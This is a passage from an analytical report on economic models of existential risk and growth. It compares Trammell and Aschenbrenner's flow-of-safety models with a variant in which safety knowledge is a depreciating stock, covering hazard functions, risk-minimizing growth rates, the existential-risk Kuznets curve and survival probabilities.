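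### Risk from developing technology

So far the danger has come from having a technology, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner call state risk. Danger can also come from developing it. A laboratory may release a pathogen while studying it, or a new AI system may do harm as soon as someone switches it on. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this transition risk and model it by adding the speed of progress to the hazard:

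hazard = h × A^α × s^ζ × x^β

The new exponent ζ (zeta) is the percentage by which the hazard rises when technology advances 1 percent faster. When ζ = 0, the formula is the same as the old one.

If policy doesn't change, doubling the speed of growth multiplies the yearly hazard by 2^ζ and halves the time spent at each level, so it multiplies cumulative risk by 2^(ζ−1). At ζ = 1 the two effects cancel. This is the case in a 2016 model by the economist Charles Jones that treats progress as Russian roulette, where each step forward carries a given chance of disaster. Faster growth then changes when the risks are taken but not their total. Acceleration reduces cumulative risk when ζ is below 1. It increases the risk when ζ is above 1, because experiments are then more dangerous when many happen at once.

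The same two kinds of risk matter for the pace of AI development. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* explains that making the same gains more slowly adds months of exposure to existing models and leaves the risk from each step forward unchanged. A pause does remove the risk from new steps while it lasts.

A planner who is already sacrificing consumption will respond to faster progress by sacrificing more. Take ζ = 1 with the simulation's β and γ, and double the speed for a short time. The planner cuts x by about 24 percent, so the yearly hazard rises by only 15 percent when it would otherwise have doubled. Since civilization passes through these technology levels in half the time, cumulative risk over the stretch falls to about 57 percent of what it was. The threshold at which acceleration becomes dangerous moves from ζ = 1 up to

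ζ = 1 + β/(γ − 1)

which is 5 with these numbers. The table shows what doubling the speed for a short time does to the cumulative risk over the stretch of technology covered.

| ζ | If policy stays the same | If the planner responds (after t*) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | halves | halves |
| 1 | stays the same | falls to 57% |
| 2 | doubles | falls to 66% |
| 5 | rises sixteenfold | stays the same |

This large shift requires that the planner has already begun to sacrifice. Before t*, which is where the simulation places the present day, a small acceleration provokes no response and the threshold stays at 1. The shift also requires that a single safety measure can cover many experiments at once. Testing sewage for new pathogens costs the same however many laboratories are active, whereas every laboratory needs its own protective equipment. Trammell and Aschenbrenner concede that their formula overstates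 the advantage of doing risky things at the same time, and they offer it only to show that a policy response can change the answer.

Transition risk also changes the conclusion about stagnation. If all risk came from new developments, stopping completely would be the safest path, because civilization would never run the later experiments. Slowing down would only delay them.

### The growth rate that minimizes risk

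The revised paper combines state risk and transition risk. In its abstract, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth rate with the lowest cumulative risk "is typically positive and may easily be high", and that below this rate faster development involves no trade-off between consumption and survival. A passage from the revision, quoted by 2PM, explains why. If the hazard rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation, faster growth adds transition risk but reduces exposure to state risk. The safest growth rate is then finite, but it is above zero as long as there is any state risk.

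The safest growth rate depends on the sizes of the two risks, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose state risk is 0.1 percent a year at any growth rate, while transition risk is 0.02 percent a year at 2 percent growth and rises with the square of growth. At 2 percent growth, civilization then runs a 0.06 percent risk for each 1 percent of progress. That risk is lowest, at about 0.045 percent, when growth is about 4.5 percent a year. If state risk were only 0.01 percent a year and transition risk were unchanged, the safest growth rate would be about 1.4 percent, and a world growing at 2 percent would be safer if it slowed down.

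Whether the world should speed up depends on how much of today's danger comes from technology that already exists, which nobody has measured, so a positive risk-minimizing rate is not enough to show that it should. Someone who worries mainly about nuclear arsenals has a reason to want faster progress, while someone who thinks nearly all the danger lies in building the next generation of AI may accept the same mathematics and want slower progress.

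### The limits that Trammell and Aschenbrenner set

The argument applies only if everything that affects risk speeds up equally. If pathogen engineering speeds up but vaccine development doesn't, society is on a different path, and the level-by-level sum no longer applies. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that speeding up vaccines and slowing pathogen engineering may well do more for safety than changing the pace of all research.

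Much of the benefit of growth in this model comes from making regulation severe sooner, so the argument does not oppose regulating dangerous technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner distance themselves from the investor Marc Andreessen, whose 2023 manifesto against heavy regulation of AI could imply that society should never give up much consumption for safety. They write that if that view is correct, it is not for reasons their paper presents.

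The result depends most on the assumption that policy is optimal, or will eventually become so. The paper gives an example in which safety measures improve on a fixed schedule, regardless of growth, and acceleration makes catastrophe certain. It concludes that slowing down lowers cumulative risk only if a policy failure is "severe and lasting enough" to outweigh the benefits of growth, and it calls for research on how actual policy goes wrong.

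In the flow model, greater danger gives the planner more reason to be careful. Competition between firms could reverse this effect. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) models rival firms that push a dangerous technology forward. When the risk persists even after a firm stops, a uniformly higher hazard prolongs the race, because firms already facing severe danger have little future left to protect.

### Six results to test against a stock

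If safety is a stock of knowledge, each of these results from the flow model could weaken or fail:

1. Humanity has a chance of lasting survival when γ is above 1, provided that technology keeps growing fast enough.
2. The hazard peaks at t*, the date when sacrificing consumption first becomes worthwhile, and no earlier safety effort can move that date.
3. After t*, when society becomes richer or expects a better future, it gives up more for safety and the hazard falls at once.
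4. Past neglect has no lasting cost: a society that survives it and then adopts the best policy is as safe as one that was always careful.
5. Reaching the same technology levels sooner lowers cumulative risk, and a ten-year leap removes ten years of hazard.
6. Permanent stagnation makes catastrophe certain, and so does growth that slows down too quickly.

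## How did the original 2020 model treat safety?

In Aschenbrenner's first model, unlike the 2024 model, some of what a society did for safety in the past affects its risk today. Safety workers protect society only while they are at work, but safety scientists make discoveries that last forever. Oxford's Global Priorities Institute published the model as Working Paper 6-2020. The equations and numbers below come from Aschenbrenner's draft of 2 September 2019, whose abstract nearly matches the working paper's except for the last sentence.

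### Yearly goods made with lasting ideas

The economy in this model has a consumption side and a safety side. Each side employs workers, who make goods, and scientists, who produce ideas that make the workers more productive. In the version that Aschenbrenner simulates, the yearly output of safety goods is

H = B × number of safety workers

where B is the stock of safety ideas. H is a flow. If the safety workers went home, H would drop to zero the same day, however many ideas B contained.

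Some of his examples of safety goods fit this well, such as the protective measures in a pathogen laboratory, where people have to follow the procedures every day. Others, such as non-proliferation treaties and better locks on nuclear weapons, fit badly. A good lock works for decades, but in the model, society has to produce it again every year.

The stock of ideas follows a different rule:

new safety ideas per year = S^λ × B^φ

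where S is the number of safety scientists. The exponent λ is between 0 and 1, and a low value means that research is hard to hurry. Aschenbrenner's simulation uses λ = 0.3, so doubling the yearly output of safety ideas takes about ten times as many scientists. The exponent φ is below 1, and it measures how much existing ideas help people find new ones. At his value of 5/6, a society with twice as many ideas discovers 78 percent more of them each year, which is a smaller percentage addition to what it already knows. So the percentage growth rate of ideas eventually declines unless the number of scientists keeps rising.

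The rule has no term for loss, so the depreciation rate d in the stock equation is zero, which means a safety idea from 1950 is just as useful in 2050.

Because of this stock, neglecting safety research keeps the hazard higher even after the neglect ends. Suppose two societies have the same consumption and the same number of safety workers, but one neglected research and has half as many safety ideas. That society produces half as much H, so with the simulation's exponents its hazard is 23 percent higher, and it needs twice as many safety workers to close the gap. In the 2024 model, it could close the gap immediately by copying the other society's policy.

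Aschenbrenner took the rule for ideas from a 1995 growth model by Charles Jones, and the division into two sectors from Jones's 2016 paper, which also contains the Russian-roulette model of progress. In that paper, people buy life-saving goods to lower their own chance of dying, and that chance depends only on how much each person spends on them. Aschenbrenner changed the model so that consumption creates danger. He also made the danger depend on totals rather than amounts per person, because the chance that an engineered pathogen escapes depends on how much hazardous biotechnology there is in the world.

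### Three kinds of world

These two changes give the hazard function

hazard = h × C^ε ÷ H^η

where C is total consumption, H is total safety output and h sets the scale. The danger exponent ε is the percentage by which the hazard rises when consumption rises by 1 percent. The protection exponent η is the percentage by which it falls when safety output rises by 1 percent. (Aschenbrenner writes β for η, but β has another meaning in the 2024 model.)

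If consumption and safety output both double, the hazard is multiplied by 2^(ε−η). With ε = 0.4 and η = 0.3, it rises by 7 percent. Aschenbrenner calls this the scale effect and notes that earlier models of catastrophe by Martin and Pindyck, and by Aurland-Bredesen, implicitly set it to zero.

The size of the scale effect a society can cope with depends on how productive research is. In this model, economic growth comes from ideas, which come from people, so population growth ultimately drives economic growth. When the population grows by 1 percent a year, output per person eventually grows by R percent a year, where R = λ/(1 − φ), and total output grows by 1 + R percent.

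If safety always gets the same share of workers and scientists, consumption and safety output grow equally fast. The hazard then falls if η is larger than ε and rises without limit if ε is larger.

Suppose society freezes consumption per head and puts all further progress into safety. Total consumption still grows by 1 percent a year with the population, which raises the hazard by ε percent. Safety output grows by at most 1 + R percent a year, which lowers the hazard by at most η × (1 + R) percent. If ε is larger than η × (1 + R), the hazard still rises. Society could then keep it from rising only by letting consumption per head shrink forever, until life was worse than death.

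| Condition | Safety keeps a fixed share of effort | Best policy, γ above 1 | Best policy, γ at or below 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε below η | Hazard falls to zero, survival possible | Hazard falls to zero, survival possible | Hazard falls to zero, survival possible |
| ε between η and η × (1 + R) | Hazard rises without limit | Hazard falls to zero, survival possible | Hazard stops falling, or falls too slowly; catastrophe certain |
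| ε above η × (1 + R) | Hazard rises without limit | Catastrophe certain | Catastrophe certain |

The existential-risk Kuznets curve occurs in the middle row, where the wealth effect matters because humanity can survive only if the share of people working on safety rises. When ε is below η, growth makes the world safer without any special effort, and if γ is low enough, that share even shrinks towards zero under the best policy.

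In the middle row, a 1 percent cut in consumption lowers the hazard by ε percent. In the long run the planner moves people into safety work until this gain just balances the welfare lost. The same balance holds in the 2024 model after t*, with β in place of ε. So here too the hazard eventually falls (γ − 1) times as fast as consumption per head grows. The stock of ideas changes how fast consumption can grow and what the planner has to do to get there, but not this relation.

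For the bottom row, Aschenbrenner adds that halting population growth would bring only temporary relief, because safety technology would stop improving. That is too strong, since under his rule a constant number of safety scientists would keep adding ideas forever, though the percentage growth rate would shrink.

### Which world is ours?

Aschenbrenner argues from history that ε exceeds η. World output has grown manyfold over the past century, and the risk of technological catastrophe has arguably grown too. The share of output that goes to safety has probably also risen, since hardly anyone worked on existential risk a century or two ago. If risk rose while safety's share held steady or increased, the formula implies that ε is larger than η.

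The inference is valid, but the evidence for its premises is weak. Aschenbrenner found no good data on safety spending. As evidence that risk has risen, he cites the existence of nuclear weapons and similar dangers, and the Doomsday Clock, which shows the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*' own judgement of how close the world is to disaster.

Whether ε also exceeds η × (1 + R) depends on R. A 2010 survey by Jones and Paul Romer gives 0.5 to 2 as a plausible range for the whole economy. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues later found sharply diminishing returns to research in many industries, which suggests a value near the low end. With η = 0.3, the hopeless region begins at ε = 0.9 if R is 2, but at ε = 0.45 if R is 0.5. Aschenbrenner's illustrative value of 0.4 is not far below 0.45. He writes that the hopeless case "appears surprisingly possible" but sets it aside, partly because he thinks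 the middle case is likelier and partly because no action could matter in a doomed world.

The 2019 abstract ends with a warning that catastrophe may be impossible to avert if the scale effect is large and research quickly reaches diminishing returns. The 2020 abstract omits this warning and describes risk as following an inverted U "with moderate parameters". Someone who read only that abstract would not learn that risk never declines under other parameters, which the 2019 draft treats as real possibilities.

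The three-way division also assumes that ε and η stay constant for centuries, which they might not. If future safety methods are far more potent than today's, someone who measured both exponents perfectly now could place the world in the bottom row when it will later move to the top one. People could also switch from dangerous goods to safe ones of equal value. Consumption would then stay the same but carry less risk per unit, which amounts to lowering ε by choice. The claim that catastrophe is inevitable whatever people do is therefore much less well supported than the claim that richer people have reason to pay more for survival. The second claim requires only that the value of life rise faster than consumption, regardless of the shape of the hazard function.

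### The simulated path

For his simulation Aschenbrenner chose γ = 1.5, ε = 0.4, η = 0.3, a discount rate of 2 percent and population growth of 1 percent. He then searched for values of the other parameters that would make one year on the path resemble the present. His targets for that year were a year of life worth 4 years' consumption, growth in consumption per head of about 1 percent a year, about 95 percent of workers making consumption goods, and a hazard of about 0.1 percent. The search gave λ = 0.3 and φ = 5/6, which makes R 1.8 and puts the simulated world well within the middle row.

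The path covers 1,600 years, with the present at year 600, when almost everyone works on consumption. As people grow richer, workers begin to move into safety, and scientists follow considerably later. Growth in safety output speeds up at first because more people are applying existing ideas, and growth in the ideas themselves picks up afterwards.

The conditions for the best policy may explain why workers move into safety before scientists do. The ratio of safety scientists to consumption scientists equals the same ratio for workers, multiplied by terms that include the growth of safety ideas relative to that of consumption ideas. While safety ideas grow more slowly, this relative growth term delays the shift of scientists into safety. So although the model contains a lasting stock of knowledge, the simulated society first responds to danger by increasing its yearly spending on safety.

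The hazard starts low, rises and then falls, all very slowly. Aschenbrenner remarks that anyone who looked only at the few hundred years around the present would probably see only rising risk. With these values, his formulas imply that in the long run consumption per head grows by about 0.5 percent a year and the hazard falls by about 0.24 percent a year, so it takes some 280 years to halve.

His estimate of the chance of lasting survival from today is 19.3 percent. The 2024 simulation gives about 65 percent with the same current hazard, γ and discount rate. Its hazard peaks about 25 years from now and then falls nearly twice as fast as in his model. The difference comes from the change of model and the parameters chosen to illustrate it, not from new evidence about the world, so neither figure is much use as a forecast.

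Aschenbrenner also simulated faster growth by letting the population grow at 2 percent for 30 years around the present. The hazard rises above its old path for so long that an observer hundreds of years later would still conclude that growth had made the world more dangerous. But the hazard peaks sooner, and the chance of survival rises to 20.8 percent. A boom followed by a bust that returns the population to its old path (2 percent growth for 40 years, then none for 40) lowers the chance of survival by about 0.17 percentage points. The extra people join both sides of the economy, so a faster-growing society also produces safety ideas faster.

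These results call for some caution. Aschenbrenner solved the model backwards from its long-run state, because solving it forwards gave unreliable answers, and he looked for the best fit among the several solutions his search found. The path also assumes that the population keeps growing by 1 percent a year, which multiplies it more than 20,000 times over the next thousand years. This could be read as growth in the number of effective researchers, but it is still a strong assumption, and the model depends on it because safety knowledge grows at a steady rate only if the number of scientists does.

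### Does danger come from consumption or from technology?

The Kuznets curve matters to people who want to reduce existential risk because of an argument in Thorstad (2022), *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*. Thorstad argued that a high estimate of existential risk tends to weaken the case for reducing it. Suppose every century carries the same one-in-five chance of catastrophe, so that humanity survives four more centuries on average. Removing this century's risk completely raises the average to five. If the risk were one in a hundred, removing it for this century would raise the average from 99 to 100. The gain is one century either way, far less than the vast future that advocates have in mind.

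The gain can be vast only if the risk later falls. Aschenbrenner agrees, so the dispute is over whether growing wealth is a good reason to expect it to fall.

Thorstad objects that the 2020 model ties danger to consumption, when the worst risks plausibly come from technology. In the hazard function, the ideas used to make consumption goods affect the hazard only through the goods themselves. In the model, a society that learned how to build a deadly pathogen but consumed no more than before would face the same hazard. If its consumption doubled because people ate in better restaurants, the hazard would rise by 32 percent.

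One reply is that production is a sensible thing to count because a design on paper harms nobody until someone builds it. That works tolerably for carbon emissions, where the damage grows with the quantity produced. It works less well for a pathogen, because one laboratory is enough to cause the harm, and total output is a poor guide to whether that laboratory exists.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner answered this criticism in 2024 by letting technology raise the hazard directly. Their model also does without endless population growth, because its technology improves at a given rate. But it simplifies the original model by dropping the separate stock of safety ideas.

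In the 2019 model, the planner could move scientists from consumption to safety. Aschenbrenner presented this as a formal version of Nick Bostrom's "differential technological development", the idea that safety depends on how fast protective technologies advance relative to dangerous ones. The 2024 model has a single technology, so the planner can no longer choose the direction of research and decides only how much output to give up.

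In the 2019 model, whether a society can contain its own growth depends on how difficult safety research is, as measured by λ and φ, which economists can at least try to estimate. The 2024 model instead assumes the corresponding condition, that β exceeds α. It also has no counterpart to the top row of the table, where humanity can survive whatever the value of γ. Safety counts for more than consumption in that row, so the hazard falls to zero even when the best policy lets safety output grow more slowly than consumption. The 2024 corollary that survival is possible only if γ is above 1 excludes this case, because it requires that technology always raises the hazard when policy stays the same.

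The technological solutions in the December 2025 abstract by Trammell and Aschenbrenner bring some of this back. They resemble the growth of B, and they can work even if people's willingness to pay doesn't change.

### One planner for a divided world

Both versions have a single planner who weighs consumption against survival on everyone's behalf. In November 2020, a commenter on the forum post *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, which presents the 2019 draft, quoted Carl Shulman's objection that the model assumes away most of the problem by treating policy on existential risk as "a global collective utility-maximizing decision."

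Nuclear weapons are an example. A planner for the whole world would not build any, because they add nothing to consumption and could end civilization. Countries build them because they fear other countries that have them, and this fear doesn't fade when people get richer. A wealthy state may refuse to fall behind a rival because it values its citizens' lives so highly. The hazard can then keep rising even with γ far above 1, and neither more consumption nor more safety ideas would remove the motive to build weapons.

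Aschenbrenner concedes part of this. He thinks real societies are unlikely to spend the optimal amount, because protection against existential risk benefits every country, whoever pays for it, and he warns against reading the curve as a prediction about any particular country. He defends the optimal path as showing the best that even perfect institutions could achieve while answering to an impatient public. That makes it a useful benchmark, but it can't support the claim that the hazard will actually start to fall.

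A defender of the model might add that it has an impatient planner but no national borders, and that impatience is a bigger obstacle to safety than national selfishness. Americans are about one in 25 of the world's people, so a US government that valued all lives equally would have at most about 25 times as much reason to prevent a catastrophe. At a discount rate of 2 percent, a steady future counts for only 50 years' worth of welfare, so a government that expected 10,000 more years and did not discount them would have 200 times as much reason.

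The comparison holds for spending on protection, such as watching for new pathogens, but not for arms races. There, a government that cares more about the distant future has more to lose from extinction but also more to gain from making sure its own side shapes that future. Rivalry also affects the two parts of the 2019 model differently. A country that pays safety workers can often keep much of the benefit at home, for instance by guarding its own laboratories. A published safety idea helps every country that can apply it, so each government has some reason to leave the research to others. Rival states are therefore most likely to neglect safety ideas, the part of safety that lasts.

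## Which long-run results survive when safety is a depreciating stock?

The 2019 and 2024 models differ in several ways, including population growth and the source of danger, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of a stock of safety knowledge. The model below is a fairer test because it changes one assumption and keeps everything else the same. It combines Aschenbrenner's hazard function with the standard equation for a stock. The model and its algebra were worked out for this report, not taken from a paper.

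Trammell and Aschenbrenner come close to this question in an appendix to the 2024 text. They note that technical change is partly directed, so the trade-off a society faces today depends on which technologies policymakers and firms chose to develop earlier. They therefore limit their claims to faster or slower movement along a given path. This leaves open what happens when today's protection comes from past safety effort.

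### The comparison model

Potential output A grows at a rate g. Society divides it between consumption C and safety spending M, so A = C + M. The hazard rate is

hazard = h × C^ε × K^(−η)

where K is protection, ε is the danger exponent and η is the protection exponent. In the flow version, K is this year's safety spending M. In the stock version, K is knowledge, and it follows

change in K over the year = M − d × K

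where d is the depreciation rate. Nothing else differs between the two.

The 2024 hazard function, written in terms of consumption, was h × A^(α−β) × C^β. This is the formula used here with ε = β and η = β − α, except that the 2024 version counts all of potential output A as protection, while this one counts only M, the part society gives up. Once society gives up most of its potential consumption, A and M are nearly equal, so the two formulas are nearly the same. The examples below therefore use the exponents of the 2024 simulation, which become ε = 2 and η = 1, along with its γ of 1.5, growth of 2 percent a year and discount rate ρ of 2 percent.

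When ε is above η, the hazard falls only if safety's share of output rises, as in the 2019 model. With a fixed share, the hazard in the example would rise by 2 percent a year.

The model is meant for the long run. It can't describe a world that has never done anything for safety, because its formula implies an infinite hazard for a society with no protection.

### How many years of spending the stock holds

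Suppose safety spending grows at the same steady rate as the economy. Spending s years ago was smaller than today's by a factor of e^(−gs), and only a fraction e^(−ds) of the knowledge it bought is still useful. Adding up all past years gives

K = M ÷ (g + d)

In the long run, the stock equals a fixed number of years of current spending. If the ratio of stock to spending starts below that number, it rises towards it, and the gap shrinks at a rate of g + d a year.

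| Knowledge lost each year, d | Stock, in years of current spending | Time to close half of a shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 35 years |
| 5% | 14 | 10 years |
| 15% | 6 | 4 years |

Because g + d is constant, K grows at the same rate as M. Depreciation affects how large the stock is and how quickly it adjusts, but not how fast it grows once growth is steady.

The flow model is the limiting case in which knowledge depreciates very fast. As d becomes very large, the stock K shrinks towards M ÷ d and adjusts almost instantly to changes in spending. Multiplying K by d then gives M, and the constant h can absorb this change of units. In the example of the guards and the locks, the flow model appeared at d = 100 percent because the accounts ran in whole years, so nothing could depreciate faster.

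### What a unit of knowledge is worth

In the stock version, one more unit of safety spending lowers the hazard in every later year, by less and less as the knowledge goes out of date. Write q for its value today. Then q is the sum over all later years of

(η × hazard ÷ K) × v × e^(−(ρ + d) × years from now) × chance of surviving until then

The first bracket is how much hazard one more unit of knowledge removes in that year, and v is again the value of civilization's future. The exponential discounts the result for both impatience and depreciation.

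Aschenbrenner's 2019 draft has a similar condition for the value of a safety idea, but without d and with a bonus for how much each idea helps in finding others.

With d at 5 percent, the benefits of a unit of safety spending arrive on average about ten years after the money is spent, after discounting, and an impatient planner values them less because of the wait. If a flow society and a stock society face the same hazard and spend the same amount on safety, the long-run value of one more unit of spending in the stock society is (g + d) ÷ (g + d + ρ + f) times its value in the flow society. Here f is a small term, about half a percent a year, for the hazard itself and its yearly decline. The ratio is about 74 percent when d is 5 percent and 87 percent when d is 15 percent. It is only 44 percent if knowledge lasts forever, because so much of the benefit lies far in the future. So at a given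 hazard, a society that discounts the future has somewhat less reason to spend more on safety if its safety work is durable.

This doesn't permanently slow the fall in risk, because a rich society has another reason to hold back consumption.

### Why the long-run rates are the same

Giving up a unit of consumption does two things in this model. It removes the danger which that consumption would have caused, and it frees output for safety. The planner balances both against the welfare lost:

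C^(1−γ) = ε × hazard × v + C × q

The left side is the welfare loss from a proportional cut in consumption. The first term on the right is the danger avoided. The second term is the value of the extra safety spending, and only this term depends on whether safety is a flow or a stock.

As society grows richer, it consumes a smaller share of what it could, and the second term matters less. In the 2024 simulation, that share falls to 2.5 percent by year 400. The safety budget is then 39 times consumption, so cutting consumption by 1 percent enlarges the budget by less than 0.03 percent. The second term is about 1 percent of the first in the flow version and even smaller in the stock version. Rich people in this model limit consumption mainly because it is dangerous, and very little to fund safety work.

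What remains is C^(1−γ) = ε × hazard × v, the condition that governs the 2024 model after its peak. For γ above 1, it again makes the hazard fall (γ − 1) times as fast as consumption grows. Combining this with the hazard function, in which K grows at g, gives

growth of consumption = η × g ÷ (ε + γ − 1)

and a hazard that falls at (γ − 1) times this rate. With the example's numbers, both rates match those of the 2024 simulation. The depreciation rate does not appear in either formula.

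The threshold for survival is still γ = 1. Below it, the hazard still settles at a constant that doesn't depend on d. With γ = 0.5, it settles at 0.5 percent a year whether safety knowledge lasts a week or forever, because society uses the whole benefit of more durable knowledge to consume more.

Aschenbrenner's 2019 model offers a partial check, because its safety ideas are a stock with no depreciation at all. His formula for the long-run growth of consumption per head is

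(η × g + (η − ε) × n) ÷ (ε + γ − 1)

where n is population growth. Without the population term, this is the formula above. So it holds with d = 0 in a model that has separate workers and scientists, and in the limit of very fast depreciation in a model that has neither.

These results describe the economy's long-run state and assume that the economy reaches it. They don't cover how long that takes, which is what treating safety as a stock affects most.

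### The same arithmetic in environmental economics

Environmental economists have mostly applied the stock equation to harm. *The Green Solow Model* finds an environmental Kuznets curve for both the flow of emissions and the stock of environmental quality. The arithmetic above suggests why both can follow this curve. If nature removes 10 percent of a pollutant each year and emissions fall by 1 percent a year, the amount in the environment settles at about 11 times annual emissions and then also falls by 1 percent a year.

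However, durability is bad in a pollutant and good in safety knowledge. If nature never removes a pollutant, its stock grows as long as anybody emits it and never falls. Safety knowledge that never depreciates also keeps accumulating.

Other environmental models are closer to the safety question. *Economic Growth, Pollution, and the Accumulation of Abatement Capital*, a system dynamics conference paper, presents a growth model in which both emissions and clean-up capital accumulate, and the accumulated emissions harm the economy. In work on environmental catastrophes going back to Cropper (1976), the chance of disaster depends on a stock that the planner controls. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* takes its hazard structure from that literature and adds a second stock, safety knowledge, that lowers the hazard.

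### What depreciation costs

Faster depreciation leaves society permanently behind where it would otherwise have been. In the long run the hazard is proportional to

K^(−η(γ−1)/(ε+γ−1))

which is K^(−0.2) with the example's numbers. Take two worlds that are alike except that safety knowledge depreciates at 5 percent a year in one and 15 percent in the other. The second has 59 percent less knowledge at every date. Its hazard is 19 percent higher and its consumption 30 percent lower, since its people have to make up for weaker protection by consuming less. Put another way, the second world has the protection that the first had 44 years earlier, and it never catches up.

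In the 2024 simulation, society faces a cumulative risk of 0.39 after the peak. A hazard 19 percent higher throughout would raise that to about 0.47 and lower the chance of surviving the decline from 68 to 63 percent. This loss is real but small next to the effect of γ or η, which determine whether the hazard falls quickly, slowly or not at all.

The comparison requires the same constant h in both worlds, and nobody can measure h. If we instead chose h separately for each depreciation rate to match the same present hazard, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner choose theirs, the gap between the two worlds would vanish, because a larger h would make up for the longer-lasting knowledge. As long as safety spending grows steadily, an economist could not tell from spending, consumption and the hazard whether safety was a flow or a stock.

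### When research gets harder

So far each unit of spending has bought one unit of knowledge, however much society already knows. Research rarely works like that. Aschenbrenner's rule for ideas can replace it:

change in K over the year = M^λ × K^φ − d × K

The exponents λ and φ keep their earlier meanings. With φ below 1, the only steady growth rate that K can have is

growth of K = λ × g ÷ (1 − φ)

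which is R × g, with R defined as in the 2019 model. Depreciation drops out once more. Both the growth of consumption and the decline of the hazard are multiplied by R. The table applies this to the example and adds the chance of surviving the decline, if the hazard starts at 0.18 percent a year and falls at its long-run pace from then on.

| R | Knowledge grows | Consumption grows | Hazard falls | Hazard halves in | Survival after the peak |
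|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1% a year | 0.4% a year | 0.2% a year | 347 years | 41% |
| 1 | 2% a year | 0.8% a year | 0.4% a year | 173 years | 64% |
| 2 | 4% a year | 1.6% a year | 0.8% a year | 87 years | 80% |

The rows cover Jones and Romer's range for the whole economy. The simple comparison model and the 2024 model both implicitly assume the middle row. If safety research is like the industries that Bloom and colleagues studied, where returns diminish sharply, the first row is more accurate, and the chance of surviving the decline is about a third lower.

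The values of λ and φ could also differ between safety research and consumption research. *Existential risk and growth deep dive 3*, a forum post from a series that Ben Snodin co-wrote, says that the key results of Aschenbrenner's model do not depend on these values being the same. In the comparison model, that is right about the direction of risk, because any positive R eventually brings the hazard down if γ is above 1. But a lower λ for safety would reduce R, so the hazard would last longer. The post raises the possibility that λ is lower for safety because many people can work in parallel more easily on AI development than on AI safety.

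There is no hopeless region here like the one in the 2019 model, where the hazard rises whatever people do. That is only because the comparison model has no population growth. With 1 percent population growth on top of 2 percent growth per head, total output grows by 3 percent a year, and safety can keep up only if

R > (ε × 1) ÷ (η × 3)

which is two-thirds in the example. At R = 0.5 catastrophe would be certain. So the exclusion of hopeless worlds depends on population growth stopping, or at least becoming slow, and on R not being too low.

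Diminishing returns also make depreciation far more costly than it looked above. Under the new rule the long-run stock is

K = (M^λ ÷ (R × g + d))^(1/(1−φ))

With Aschenbrenner's values of λ = 0.3 and φ = 5/6, the outer exponent is 6. Raising d from 5 to 15 percent then cuts the stock by a factor of about 100, because each lost idea would also have helped researchers find others. The world with faster depreciation is about 130 years behind the other, and its hazard is 2.5 times as high at every date. The hazard follows the same trend in both worlds, but it takes about a century to halve, so a 130-year delay matters a great deal for survival.

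### When technology makes knowledge obsolete

Safety knowledge may go out of date when the technology it protects against changes. For example, a method for containing one kind of pathogen may not contain the next. The depreciation rate would then depend on how fast that technology changes.

Suppose d is 1 percent a year plus twice the growth rate of technology. At 2 percent growth that gives the 5 percent used above. At 4 percent growth d rises to 9 percent, and the stock falls from about 14 years of current spending to fewer than 8. In the long run the hazard at any given level of technology is about 13 percent higher than in the slower economy. Faster growth would shrink the stock relative to spending even if d stayed at 5 percent, but the hazard would then be only 5 percent higher, so the rest of the increase is due to obsolescence. As long as growth is steady, d is still constant, so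 K grows as fast as M and the hazard keeps falling.

The outcome changes if more powerful systems make existing safeguards obsolete sooner. Suppose d rises by ψ percent for every 1 percent advance in technology. Once d is large, K is roughly M ÷ d and grows at (1 − ψ) × g. With ψ at 0.5, the hazard falls half as fast as before. With ψ at 1 or more, the stock never grows, however much society spends, and catastrophe is certain even with γ far above 1. This is the most direct way for the long-run result to fail, and it doesn't depend on preferences, so no wealth effect can prevent it.

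Depreciation is also a concern in models of AI. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* assumes in its baseline that safety knowledge neither depreciates nor loses value as AI systems become more capable, and it relaxes both assumptions in a separate exercise. A stock S of knowledge multiplies the hazard by e^(−S). The yearly addition to S depends on the share of computing power that a developer gives to safety, not on the amount. A constant share of 5 percent adds about 0.086 to S each month, so the hazard falls by 8 percent a month for as long as the work continues.

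Depreciation affects that rule differently from the comparison model. A share can't grow forever, so neither can the yearly addition to S. If S lost 15 percent a year, a constant share of 5 percent would raise it to about 6.9 at most, and the hazard would stop falling at about a thousandth of its level with no safety knowledge. That might be ample for the 18 months of rapid AI progress in the paper's baseline, which counts no danger after that period, but it would not be enough for a danger that lasts.

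The comparison model avoids this problem because safety spending grows with the economy without limit and each unit of spending still adds some safety. Depreciation does not harm the long-run trend when growing spending can outpace it.

### Growth that slows down or stops

In the 2024 model, if potential consumption grows in proportion to t^k, survival requires k to be above 5 with the example's numbers. The threshold is the same if safety is a stock K that depreciates at any constant rate d above zero, because the growth rate falls towards zero while d stays fixed, so K ends up proportional to spending. If d is zero, K is the sum of all past safety spending, which grows like t^(k+1), and k only needs to be above 4.

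Complete stagnation makes catastrophe certain in the flow model, but not always in the stock model. Suppose the economy there stops growing and from then on keeps consumption and yearly safety spending, M, constant. If knowledge depreciates at rate d, the stock levels off at M ÷ d, the hazard becomes constant, and catastrophe is again certain. If knowledge lasts forever, the stock grows by M a year and the hazard falls like t^(−η). When η is above 1, there is a chance of lasting survival without growth or further cuts in consumption.

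Aschenbrenner's claim that ending economic growth would freeze the hazard at a high level holds in his model only if depreciation is added. Even a rate of 1 percent a year would be enough, since the stock of safety ideas would then level off. Without depreciation, his rule for ideas, with φ = 5/6, implies that a fixed number of safety scientists would produce a stock that eventually grows like t^6. If consumption and the number of safety workers were also fixed, his value of η = 0.3 would make the hazard fall like t^(−1.8), fast enough for survival to be possible.

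A stagnant society would also have to keep spending on safety. In the comparison model with everlasting knowledge, an impatient planner in a stagnant economy eventually stops, and the hazard then stays where it is. This happens because each new unit of knowledge removes less of the hazard as the hazard falls, while the value of a unit of consumption stays the same once people are no longer getting richer. Survival without growth therefore requires both knowledge that never goes out of date and a society patient enough to keep adding to it when the yearly risk is already very small.

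## What happens to the peak of risk, and to past neglect, when safety takes time to build?

A stock of safety knowledge and a yearly flow of safety spending give the same long-run decline in risk once the economy has settled onto its steady path, but they differ a good deal on the way there. The numbers below come from the comparison model and appear in no paper, unless a source is named.

### From the first spending to the peak

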